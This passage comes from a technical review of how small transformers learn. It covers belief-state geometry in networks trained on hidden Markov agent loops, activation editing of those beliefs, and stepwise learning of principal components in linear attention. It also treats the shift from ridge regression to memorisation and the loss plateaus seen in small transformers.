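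These numbers are far below 8N. Ehrlich and colleagues write that networks trained on Mess3 tightly meet the bound, but the networks' counts closely match the number of components that carry 95% of the factored beliefs' variance. The bound is loose for these agents. In Mess3, the two symbols that don't belong to the new state are equally likely, so the nine entries of an agent's belief include three pairs of equal numbers. This leaves five free dimensions per agent instead of eight. The measured count is a little over two per agent, so most of the variance probably comes from the two-dimensional belief about the agent's state.

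Widening the residual stream from 60 to 240 hardly affected the number of dimensions used for three agents. At a threshold of 80%, it was 5 in every run. Even the narrowest network had room for the 19 components that carry most of the variance in the joint beliefs, so a lack of space can't explain the low count, though it might in the main five-factor network. But the experiment doesn't test for a bias towards factoring, because the joint and factored representations allow the same minimum loss when every action is visible.

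For a circle of five fractal2 agents, the network needed fewer components than predicted. The agents' factored beliefs fit in 15 dimensions, and the network needed fewer components than even those beliefs did. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that this happens because fractal2's beliefs occupy only a small part of the space available to them. That would explain a count below 15, but it doesn't fully explain why the network needed fewer components than the beliefs, since the beliefs' variance already reflects the part of the space they occupy.

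The network may also have distributed its variance differently. In an example from *Representation biases* (2025), a network had to output two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the output depended on both in the same way. A similar imbalance among the fractal2 beliefs would lower the network's effective dimension.

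### Replacing the belief about one agent

In the loop of Mess3 and fractal2, linear probes could reconstruct the beliefs about both agents after a few hundred training steps, and by step 50,000 R² was at least 0.992 for each agent. The loss came close to its theoretical minimum within about 1,000 steps. The probes fitted the current belief much better than the belief from two positions earlier, so they weren't just picking up something that changes slowly along the sequence. Their accuracy doesn't show whether the dimensions appeared one at a time.

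To test whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. They took the belief b′ about that agent from another sequence and used their encoder E, the regression from beliefs to activations, to calculate the change:

$$\Delta = E\,(b' - b).$$

They added Δ to the activation at the last position and left the belief about the other agent alone. The target was the prediction of an ideal observer with the same combination of beliefs, one replaced and one original. They measured the distance to the target by relative entropy and calculated how much of it the edit removed:

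$$\text{gap closed} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from edited output to target}}{\text{distance from unedited output to target}}.$$

The edit closed about 98% of the gap, and 97% to 99% with the agents' roles in the loop exchanged. An edit that moved the belief only part of the way towards b′ produced an output much closer to the ideal prediction for the intermediate belief than to the prediction for either end. Many of these intermediate beliefs could never arise from a real sequence, so the network had not just memorised an output for each belief it had met in training.

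This is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the output depends on the edited directions and that the belief about one agent can change without changing the belief about the other. But the two sets of directions aren't at right angles. Across the experiments, 13% to 58% of one agent's encoder subspace lay within the subspaces of the others. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the edit, the edit still closed at least 89.5% of the gap in every process where the original had worked well. A network can therefore keep beliefs separate enough to edit individually without the near-perpendicular planes that Shai and colleagues found for independent factors.

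The edit comes after the last block, when only a normalisation and the output matrix remain. It therefore shows that the output depends on the stored beliefs, but not that the network uses them to calculate beliefs at later positions. Balcells and colleagues made similar edits to pretrained language models, within the subspaces their probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as the unmodified model's when the inserted belief was appropriate to the context, and became much worse when it was unrelated.

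Replacing beliefs did not work properly in two of Ehrlich and colleagues' loops. Both contained the "simple nonunifilar source", a two-state process that emits a 1 only when it returns from its second state to its first. With Mess3 as the first agent, replacing the belief about Mess3 closed 74% of the gap between the output and its target, and replacing the belief about the source closed 90%. With the roles exchanged, replacing the belief about the source closed 69% of the gap, but replacing the belief about Mess3 widened it by 41%. After the overlapping part of the Mess3 edit was removed, the edit closed 14% of the gap, so the original edit had partly disturbed the belief about the source.

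Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause open. Overlap alone can't be the cause, because beliefs also overlapped substantially in the loops that worked. The cause may be that the source never emits two 1s in a row. After a 1, the correct probability of another is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. A network's scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so when that probability is near zero, a small change in belief requires a very large change in the scores. An encoder that maps beliefs linearly to activations can't reproduce this. If this explanation is right, a version of the source that occasionally emits a 1 from its first state should be easier to edit.

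### What happens when an agent's actions are hidden

Now suppose the observer sees only T's symbols, and U is equally likely to have sent a 0 or a 1. T is a Mess3 agent in an unknown state and emits an A. The observer's belief about T's state should be (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) if U sent a 0 and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) if U sent a 1. An A is equally likely in both cases, so the observer averages the two beliefs and gives state A a probability of 0.725. If the observer then learned that U had sent a 1, it would have to lower this probability to 0.6. The belief about T now depends on what U did, and U's action also carries information about U's hidden state.

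In matrix form, the observer has to add up the loop's matrices over all the actions U might have taken:

$$W^{(y)} = \sum_x T^{(y|x)} \otimes \tilde U^{(x|y)}.$$

Each term is a tensor product, but their sum usually isn't, so an unseen action correlates beliefs in the same way the noise did in the previous experiments. If U has three possible actions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of hidden actions after eight steps, and the correct belief is an average over all of them.

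Researchers already knew that partial observation can make a simple process hard to predict. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, note that optimal prediction can require infinitely many beliefs even when the generator has finitely many states. Infinitely many beliefs can still fit in a few dimensions, as in Mess3, where they form a fractal that lies in one plane. Hiding actions can also raise the number of dimensions, because the observer can no longer store the beliefs separately without losing information.

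To measure the increase, Ehrlich and colleagues built a loop of two agents with five states and three symbols each. Each incoming symbol rearranges the receiving agent's states in its own fixed way, apart from some noise. The agent's output mostly shows only which of three groups its new state belongs to. An observer who sees both agents needs 8 dimensions, four for each belief over five states. U's pending action adds no dimensions because its probabilities depend only on U's new state. For the same reason, the joint beliefs over 5 × 5 states vary in at most 24 dimensions. An observer who sees only one agent needs about 22 of them to cover 95% of the variance.

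The researchers generated five random versions of the loop. For each version they trained three transformers, one on both agents' symbols and one on each agent's symbols alone. The table gives the effective dimension at the end of training.

| Version | Both agents visible | One agent hidden | Other agent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| 2 | 21 | 42 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
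| 5 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| Mean | 16 | 28 | 27 |

Networks with partial observations used more dimensions than fully observing networks in all ten comparisons, by 2 to 21 components. The two comparisons within each version share a network, so the ten comparisons aren't independent. The difference in vocabulary is unlikely to explain the result, because the fully observing networks had nine tokens to represent instead of three, which should, if anything, have raised their counts.

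The agreement with theory is weaker at a threshold of 80%. In the version that Ehrlich and colleagues analysed in detail, the beliefs need 7 components when both agents are visible and 16 or 17 when one is hidden. The networks averaged 5.8 with both visible, and 6.4 and 6.2 with one hidden. Hiding an agent raised the average in some versions and lowered it in others. The additional dimensions therefore carry little variance, and their number alone doesn't show that they represent correlations between the agents.

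Every network came within about 0.004 nats of the minimum loss for its own data. In the noise experiments, by the one-token calculation, learning the correlations would lower the loss by much less than that, so the low loss doesn't prove that these networks learned them. Repeating the dimension count at every checkpoint would show whether these networks first settled near eight dimensions and expanded later.

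### Why the fully observing networks used sixteen dimensions

With both agents visible, the networks used an average of 16 dimensions, twice the predicted 8. The five-factor network had used 11, one more than predicted. Ehrlich and colleagues treat their counts as loose upper limits on the dimension of the belief representation. A linear copy of beliefs that vary in eight dimensions can vary in at most eight, however the network scales them, so a different distribution of variance can't account for the excess. In a network with a count of 16, at least eight dimensions must hold something other than beliefs.

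The networks trained on one agent used about 27 dimensions after the last block, but most of these probably don't serve the next prediction. The scores for nine tokens can vary in only eight directions that affect the probabilities, and the scores for three tokens in only two. Most of the 27 dimensions therefore affect the next-token probabilities only through the overall scale in the final normalisation. They are more likely to be left over from earlier layers.

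These leftovers could include the current token, its position and intermediate steps of the belief calculation. The intermediate steps may matter more here than in the telephone experiment. For ordinary Mess3, an attention head can approximate the correct belief by adding a separate contribution from each earlier token. When tokens rearrange the states, the result depends on the order of the rearrangements, so a simple sum works less well and the network may need more intermediate results. This could also explain why the counts for different versions ranged from 10 to 21, since some sets of rearrangements are easier to combine than others.

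Ehrlich and colleagues propose isolating the directions that represent beliefs before counting them. A regression from beliefs to activations could yield at most eight directions in the fully observing networks, so the count couldn't exceed the prediction. Researchers would learn more by measuring how much of the activations' variance the beliefs explain, and by repeating the measurement after each layer to find out where the rest comes from.

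## In-context linear regression: one principal component at a time

The measured count didn't climb one dimension at a time in any of the experiments so far. Theory predicts that it can in simplified networks, and the prediction is most precise for in-context linear regression. In this task, the model is given example pairs that follow an unfamiliar linear rule and must apply the rule to a new input. A network with two weights is enough to show why the steps occur.

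### Why a product of weights learns in an S-curve

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so that it multiplies by a = uv overall. The correct multiplier is s, which we can call the strength, and the loss is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent with very small steps, known as gradient flow, changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv).$$

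If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a\,(s-a).$$

The factor s − a is the remaining error, and the factor a is what the network has learned already. While a is tiny, the product hardly moves, although the error is at its largest. It grows exponentially, rises quickly and then levels off at s. If it starts at $a_0$, it follows an S-curve and reaches half its final height at the time $t_{1/2}$:

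$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/a_0-1)}{2s}.$$

A network now learns three such products side by side, with strengths 4, 2 and 1. The table gives their half-height times for each of three starting sizes.

| Strength s | $a_0 = 10^{-9}$ | $a_0 = 0.001$ | $a_0 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.76 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5.35 | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10.36 | 3.45 | 0 |

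When its weights start small, the model learns the strongest product of weights first. This order comes from multiplying the weights. A single weight that starts at zero obeys da/dt = s − a and reaches half its final value at t = 0.69 whatever its strength s, so single weights of different strengths would all reach that point at the same time.

The loss has clear plateaus only when $a_0$ is very small. A product takes about 2.2/s units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, almost regardless of its starting value. With $a_0 = 0.001$, the weakest product reaches 10% at time 2.35, before the middle one reaches 90% at time 2.45, so the loss has almost no flat stretch between them. With $a_0 = 10^{-9}$, that flat stretch lasts from time 5.90 to 9.26. With $a_0 = 0.5$, all three products change at the same time and the loss has no plateaus.

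Two products with the same strength and the same starting value follow the same curve, so the loss drops once for both. If both have strength 1 but one starts at 0.001 and the other at 0.0001, they reach half height at times 3.45 and 4.61. Random starting weights can therefore cause the model to learn equally useful components at different times.

### From one saddle to the next

The gradient is zero at u = v = 0, but the loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. Such a point is called a saddle. The gradient is small nearby, so a network that starts close to a saddle takes a long time to leave.

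The gradient is zero when each of the three products is either zero or fully learned, which gives 2³ = 8 points: seven saddles and the minimum. When the products start out small and equal, training passes close to only four of these points, and the loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then 0.5, then 0. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

A network can therefore plateau even when its loss could still fall substantially. On the last plateau in this example, the network could still lower its loss by 0.5, but the gradient towards that reduction is close to zero, so the loss can stay nearly flat for a long time. The late expansion in the networks trained on noisy tokens might partly be a delay of this kind.

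*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses saddles in a model with attention. Near a saddle, stable directions in weight space keep the weights close to a low-dimensional set, while movement along unstable directions grows until the weights leave the saddle. In the first stage, the key and query matrices, which determine where the model attends, stay near their tiny initial size, while two other weight matrices quickly approach rank one. So in a model where everything trains together, attention doesn't have to take part in the first step.

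### A regression problem inside the prompt

Suppose the prompt contains the input (1, 0) with the answer 3 and the input (0, 1) with the answer −1. If the rule is linear, the answer for the new input (2, 1) must be 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The next prompt follows a different rule, so memorising this one doesn't help, and the model has to learn a procedure that finds the rule from the examples.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, worked out how a single attention layer learns such a procedure. Each prompt has N examples and a new input, the query $x_q$. The inputs are D-dimensional vectors drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Λ, and the answers are $y = w\cdot x$, with a new random w for each prompt. Training minimises the squared error on the query.

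The layer is linear attention, which means that it leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention applies to its scores. It is still not a linear function of the prompt, because it multiplies parts of the prompt together. After some weights that start at zero and stay there drop out, the prediction depends on the examples only through one summary vector:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)\,(q_i\cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n .$$

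Each of the H heads uses a query vector $q_i$ to measure the new input along one direction and a key vector $k_i$ to measure the summary along one direction. The head multiplies these two numbers and scales the result by its value weight $v_i$.

Let $e_1, \dots, e_D$ be the principal components of the inputs, with variances $\lambda_1 > \dots > \lambda_D$. In a long prompt, the component of β along $e_d$ is close to $\lambda_d w_d$, where $w_d$ is the rule's component along $e_d$, so a head that reads along $e_d$ has to divide by $\lambda_d$ to predict well.

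### One component per drop

Three weights multiply each other in every head, so the S-curve returns in a slightly different form. Zhang and colleagues assume that the growing head has $k = q = v e_d$, which their simulations support. The many equations for the weights then reduce to one, in suitable units of time:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda_d^2 v^2 - \lambda_d^3\, c_d\, v^5, \qquad c_d = 1+\frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N}.$$

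Here tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs, and $c_d$ is close to 1 for long prompts. The v² term makes the head grow very slowly at first, and the v⁵ term stops the growth once the head reaches the right size.

In the paper's main experiment, the inputs have four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the layer has four heads. Each prompt contains 31 examples. The table shows the loss predicted by the theory's formula for each plateau.

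| Components learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In all six runs, each from a different random start, the loss dropped abruptly four times and plateaued at the predicted levels. During each drop, the key and query weights of one head grew and lined up with the next principal component. Training could stall at any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations of learned and unlearned components, but the network passed through only five, because it learned the components in order of decreasing variance.

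On the plateau after m drops, the layer performs principal component regression, applying the rule using only the first m components of the input. Suppose that in the example with the answer 5, the inputs vary mostly along their first coordinate. With long prompts, a layer that has learned one component predicts 3 × 2 = 6, and after the next drop it predicts 5. The layer stores the components of the training data as a whole in its weights and doesn't recompute them for each prompt, which is why a loss of 0.14 remains at the end. Ordinary least squares would recover the rule exactly from 31 noise-free examples, but the layer divides by the average variances instead of the variances of the examples in the prompt.

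Later plateaus last longer. For heads of equal starting size, the wait is proportional to $1/\lambda_d^2$, so it is 16 times as long for a variance of 0.1 as for 0.4. The wait also depends on how much the next head has grown when the previous drop ends. That growth depends on the random initialization and all the earlier training, so later drops come at more variable times.

### Dormant and active heads

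Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the same sequence from a more general account of two-layer networks with small starting weights. They divide a network's units (neurons or attention heads) into dormant units, whose weights are near zero, and active units, which already affect the output. Their method approximates training by updating the two groups in turn.

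During a plateau, the active units stay at their optimum and each dormant unit develops independently, driven by its utility, which is the average product of its output and the error that the active units leave. A dormant unit turns much faster than it grows, so it first finds a direction with high utility and then grows along it. When one unit becomes large enough to affect the error, it joins the active group. All active units then adjust together and the loss drops. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of each unit that is still dormant.

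For a linear attention head whose key and query both point along $e_d$, the utility is proportional to $\lambda_d^2$ until an active head covers $e_d$, and zero afterwards. The variance is squared because it enters through both the summary β and the query. The next head to grow therefore aligns with the remaining component that has the largest variance. Because the components are perpendicular, the new head's size can change without affecting the earlier heads. Kunin and colleagues arrive at the same plateau losses as Zhang and colleagues.

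The method also shows why the starting size matters so much for attention. The utility that a unit must accumulate before it becomes active depends on its starting size r and on how many weights multiply one another:

$$\ln\frac1r \ \text{ for two weights}, \qquad \frac1r - 1 \ \text{ for three.}$$

Reducing r from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this threshold from 4.6 to 6.9 for two weights, but from 99 to 999 for three.

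Kunin and colleagues' proof that their approximation converges to true gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, much like the three products above. For attention, they assume that heads line up instantly and derive a lower limit on the time of each drop. They check the full sequence numerically and find close agreement.

A network with nonlinear units, trained to add numbers modulo 20, also learned in steps. Each number was encoded as a shifted copy of one pattern, made of three cosine waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, from largest amplitude to smallest. The shifted copies of a single wave span a plane, so each step should add two dimensions to the network's outputs instead of one.

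### What removes the steps

Many theoretical studies merge the key and query matrices of each head into one matrix. Zhang and colleagues show that this changes the course of training completely. The merged layer has only two kinds of fixed point, one with nothing learned and one with everything learned, and its loss drops once. If all input directions have variance 1, its growth even follows the two-weight equation, with a single S-curve for all D directions:

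$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(\sqrt D - \Big(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\Big)a\right).$$

A merged head multiplies a full D × D matrix by a single value weight. Once that weight has grown, it speeds up learning in every direction at once. With enough heads, the merged and separate layers can represent the same functions, and both end at the same solution. Whether a network learns in steps therefore depends on how its weights multiply one another as well as on the data.

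Ordinary transformers keep keys and queries separate, but each head can use more than one direction, and the number of directions is the head's rank. In simulations with eight input components, the loss plateaued at eight levels when heads had rank 1. Heads of rank 2 produced four clear plateaus, after learning 0, 2, 4 and 6 components, and heads of rank 4 produced only two, after 0 and 4. The directions within a head share a value weight, so the first is slow to learn and the others follow quickly. In the main five-process transformer, three heads share a width of 120, which would normally give each a rank of 40. By this theory, one head could learn all ten belief directions without a noticeable pause.

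A larger starting scale also shortens the plateaus. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting scale of the separate layer from 0.02 to 0.8. At the largest scale, the loss decayed without steps. They note that practical starting scales often fall between these extremes and produce a loss curve that mixes the two shapes.

The form of the initialization also matters. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initializes the key and query matrices as the same small multiple of the identity matrix, so no head has to rotate towards a component. In the limit analyzed, the layer only rescales features along fixed principal directions, and the scaling along each direction follows its own equation.

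A network can learn components with equal variance together or separately, as the two-weight example suggests. When Zhang and colleagues used the variances 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs still paused between equal components because the heads had different random starts, while others did not. The five-process network could likewise have learned the identical Mess3 factors at different times, even though they were equally useful.

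Putting the softmax back has less effect than one might expect. With separate keys and queries of rank 1, the loss still fell in several drops, although the stretches between them were slow rather than flat. The merged version still had a single drop. A partial explanation comes from long prompts with normally distributed inputs. If a head compares each example with a vector z, the softmax gives an example with input x a weight proportional to $e^{x\cdot z}$. Weighting a normal distribution in this way shifts its mean by Λz, so the average answer becomes

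$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(w\cdot x)\,e^{x\cdot z}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{x\cdot z}\big]} = w\cdot\Lambda z ,$$

which is exactly what linear attention computes. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) builds on the link between the two to compare the training of a softmax layer on finite prompts with that of a linear layer on infinitely long ones, again from a small start. Neither result covers a transformer with many layers and feed-forward blocks.

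### Components of the inputs and components of the activations

The principal components in this theory are those of the inputs, whereas the effective dimension counts those of the activations. The linear attention layer receives each x as part of a token vector, so the token vectors vary in all D directions both before and after training starts. The layer writes its prediction into a single coordinate, so the number of principal components in its residual stream would not rise in steps during training.

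The steps should be visible inside the heads. For each prompt, head i computes the number $q_i\cdot x_q$, so the four heads give a vector with four entries. By the formulas above, after all four drops these entries carry 31%, 28%, 24% and 17% of the variance, compared with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the inputs. Reaching 95% of the variance takes all four entries, so the effective dimension is 4. After m drops, m heads are large and the effective dimension is m.

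The count would start above 1 rather than at zero, because the four query vectors are tiny but random before training and the effective dimension ignores overall size. It would fall to 1 when the first head outgrew the others and then climb to 4. The five-process network also showed a fall, followed by a slight rise.

The process is easier to see in the combined weight matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i q_i^\top$, whose rank rises by one with each drop in the loss. Whether rank grows similarly in the weights of ordinary transformers is a separate empirical question.

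### A general rule that gives way to memorised ones

Zhang and colleagues drew a new rule for every prompt. When they instead used one fixed rule for some prompts, the merged layer began to memorise it. The larger the share of these prompts, the lower the training loss just after the first drop.

Carroll and colleagues studied this competition in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They drew a set of M rules from a normal distribution, and each training sequence followed one of them. M ranged from 1 to 32,768 across networks, and one more network trained on an unlimited supply of new rules. Each sequence had 16 input-answer pairs, with eight numbers per input and some noise in the answers. The larger sets contained the smaller ones, so the researchers could compare all the networks on the same first rule.

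Such a network could plausibly learn either of two procedures. The first is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimated rule towards zero. It's the best method when any rule can occur. The second computes how probable each of the M training rules is given the examples, then averages the rules, weighted by these probabilities.

The simplest case has one number per input and two training rules, slopes 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.125, as in the experiment. If the prompt contains the single pair x = 0.5, y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125) = 0.67. The memorising procedure gives the slope −1 a weight of only e⁻⁴ relative to the slope 1, so it estimates 0.96. The memorising procedure is clearly better on the training rules. But if the true slope is 0.5, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5, while the memorising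 procedure's estimate moves towards 1, the nearest training slope.

The transformers' final procedure depended on M. Those with up to 128 rules finished close to the memorising procedure, and those with 362 or more finished close to ridge regression. The networks with 182 and 256 rules finished somewhere between the two.

For 16 to 128 rules, the networks' loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. In a principal component analysis, the training trajectories also bent towards ridge regression before turning away, and the second component roughly separated ridge regression from memorising. With few rules, the trajectories went almost straight to memorising, and they bent further towards ridge regression as the number of rules increased. The first two components explained only 27.5% of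 the variance, so the plot omits most of the change during training.

These steps differ from those of principal component regression. All eight input directions have the same variance here, so the data provide no order for learning them. A linear attention layer also keeps every component it has learned when it adds another, which helps it with any new rule. The transformers' predictions on familiar rules improved, but they lost part of a general ability in the process.

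### Loss against complexity

The memorising procedure has the lower training loss for every finite M, so it's easy to see why a network would end there. The harder part is why it would approach ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the weight of evidence against a solution is approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda\,\ln n ,$$

where ℓ is its average loss and λ, here, is its local learning coefficient. The coefficient measures complexity by how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move a little. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, λ is low.

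The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorising but a complexity coefficient 20 lower. At n = 1,000, its loss term is 10 higher and its complexity term is 138 lower, so ridge regression is preferred. Above about n = 20,000, memorising is preferred.

The measurements mostly fit this account. As M grows, the difference in loss between the two procedures shrinks, which should make the detour more likely. The coefficient of the fully trained memorising networks rises with M and passes that of the ridge networks at about the values of M where the detour begins to appear. But it stops rising above 32 rules, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suspect these networks only partly approximate the memorising procedure.

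A larger gap in the theory is that the formula describes Bayesian inference on n data points, whereas the networks learn by taking gradient steps. If the formula applied directly to training, every network with a finite M would eventually move away from ridge regression, but those with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but leave the question open.

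As with the noisy tokens, the network may first learn whatever lowers the loss fastest. If that is ridge regression, the detour would occur even if complexity played no role. Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficients from networks at the end of training, so their results don't show whether speed or complexity explains the detour. A better test would compare two solutions that lower the loss equally fast at the start but have different coefficients.

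The local learning coefficient also doesn't count activation directions, so a solution that is more complex by this measure need not have a higher effective dimension. It might here, because although both procedures estimate a rule with eight entries, a network that stored the probability of each of 128 training rules could use up to 127 dimensions for those probabilities. Counting the components of the activations before and after the network turns away from ridge regression would show whether they use more dimensions when it starts to memorise.

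## Loss plateaus, sudden drops and weight changes that grow in rank

The exact theory of learning one component at a time covers a single layer of linear attention. Ordinary transformers also have feed-forward blocks and a softmax, but their loss can still stay flat and then drop suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined small transformers during the flat stretch. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16 and writes 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number, and each later answer is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. If the input begins 5, 14, 9, the answers begin 5, 2, 6.

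The main network has one layer with one attention head and a feed-forward block. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax at first because it can slow learning by making gradients vanish. When they put it back, the plateau became longer, but the loss still dropped after it. Networks with two, four and six layers also had a plateau and a drop.

On the plateau, the networks had often already learned an easy part of the task:

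| Task | What the network must do | What it gets right on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | Add neighbouring numbers modulo 17 | The first answer, a copy |
| Prefix sum | Keep a running total modulo 17 | The first answer, a copy |
| Permutation | Put tokens into a stated order | The right tokens in the wrong order |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to four digits | The final carry, 0 or 1 |
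| Histogram | Count how often each token occurs | Almost nothing, as nearly all outputs repeat |
| Reverse, copy | Write the input backwards or unchanged | The plateau is too short to tell |

### Hidden states that point the same way

Early in training on the moving-window sum, the hidden states at different answer positions become nearly parallel. Their average cosine rises to about 0.95, where 1 means exactly parallel. This average leaves out the first answer, which the network gets right. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. The outputs also become repetitive, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the answers are the same as the next one.

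Some repetition is expected from any predictor that hasn't learned which inputs matter. Of the 256 possible pairs of inputs, 16 add up to 0 modulo 17 and 15 add up to each other value. For every answer after the first, such a predictor therefore does best by assigning a probability of 6.25% to 0 and 5.86% to each other number. If it always outputs the most probable token, it will write 0 for all of these answers.

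The prefix-sum task fits this explanation. Its answers never repeat immediately, so a predictor that had learned only this would switch between a few tokens. Gopalani and Hu found that the outputs contained few distinct tokens but no increase in immediate repeats, and the average cosine still reached 0.8. They also found that repetition is easy to learn. When the task was to write the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step raised the average cosine to about 0.5. They leave open why the collapse happens.

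The collapse appears only after the attention layer. Before that layer, the vectors don't become parallel and their lengths hardly change. Attention then adds a large vector that is nearly the same at every position. This vector outweighs the differences between tokens but doesn't erase them.

A high cosine therefore doesn't imply a low effective dimension. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector with squared length 19 and a random deviation with average squared length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. The average cosine is about 0.95, and without centring a single component accounts for 95% of the total. Centring removes the shared vector and raises the effective dimension to 95. Gopalani and Hu measured cosines, which don't involve centring, so their networks are close to one-dimensional only in the uncentred sense.

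Even in that sense, the collapse is the opposite of a compact belief code, because positions that need different answers have almost the same vector and the loss stays flat. In the five-factor network, the dimension fell early, as the loss was falling, and the remaining directions separated contexts that needed different predictions. A network could also solve the moving-window sum with a compact code, by spacing the 17 possible answers evenly around a circle. This would take only two dimensions, but the average cosine between positions would be about zero, and a linear readout could pick out every answer.

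### Attention improves before the loss does

Each answer depends on only one or two of the inputs. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of the head's total attention on these inputs rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely falls, but this share already grows noticeably, and the repetition and the collapse begin to fade.

To test whether attention causes the delay, the researchers scaled it during training. Multiplying the attention on the relevant inputs by 10 from the first step shortened the plateau, and the average cosine peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau and the collapse last much longer.

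They also fixed the embeddings and the key and query weights at their values from a trained network, then retrained the later layers from a random start. The plateau disappeared, and the average cosine reached only about 0.45. When they also supplied the trained value and output weights, it reached about 0.15. A long plateau remained when they instead supplied a trained feed-forward block, or the trained embeddings and output layer together.

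These results only partly match the S-curve of two multiplied weights, where fixing either weight at its final value would remove the plateau. Here, fixing the attention weights at their final values helps, but fixing the feed-forward block does not. This may be because attention scores are a product of keys and queries, so learning that product is still slow even when everything after the attention layer is already correct.

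A sudden drop in the loss can also come from gradual changes across many parts of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to copy earlier patterns, and their largely additive contributions together produced a sharp transition. In such a network, a sudden drop in the loss would not imply a jump in the number of directions used.

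### Attention patterns in order of importance

The moving-window sum has one main plateau. To get several, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, built sequences in which some past tokens matter more than others. In their main example, the next token depends on the previous twelve, in three groups of four:

$$x_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(A_1\bar x_1 + A_2\bar x_2 + A_3\bar x_3\big).$$

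Here $\bar x_k$ is the average of the one-hot vectors for the four tokens in group k. The matrices $A_k$ are random rotations or reflections multiplied by different scales. The four most recent tokens have the largest scale and so the most influence.

A one-block transformer with three softmax heads starts with uniform attention. By step 60, all three heads attend mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head has switched to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attends to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues also trained transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions came close to those of each restricted network in turn. At each stage, the full network had therefore learned both where to attend and how to use those tokens.

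The stages became less distinct as the scales became more similar. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one at random and then the other two together. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, all heads stayed identical and the network never learned any pattern beyond the first.

Merging each head's key and query matrices made little difference here, although in linear attention it reduced several drops to one. This is probably because softmax weights add up to 1, so a head that attends fully to one group cannot attend to another. This constraint would preserve the stages even without separate keys and queries.

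Yüksel and colleagues' proofs cover a simpler regression problem, with independent inputs, one position per group, attention that depends only on position, and squared error. In this setting, identical heads all converge to the most important pattern, and each supplies an equal share of it. Heads that start a distance ε apart stay close to this common path for a time proportional to ln(1/ε).

Another theorem covers one head moving away from its old position, assuming the other heads adjust much faster. At first the departing head still attends partly to the old position, where its new value matrix adds an unwanted term that the other heads cancel. With three heads, if the departing one has the value matrix V′ and still puts half its attention on the old position, each of the other two contributes −V′/4. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same cancellation in a simplified transformer trained on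 the original task. The theorems start from separate idealised conditions, so they don't prove the whole sequence from random weights to three specialised heads.

These clear stages in attention would hardly change the dimension count of the output scores. If there are d possible tokens, $\bar x_1$ varies in d − 1 directions, and multiplying it by $A_1$ preserves that number. So after the first stage, the scores already vary in as many directions as can affect the probabilities. The next two stages make the scores more accurate within those directions.

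### Embeddings that gain one direction at a time

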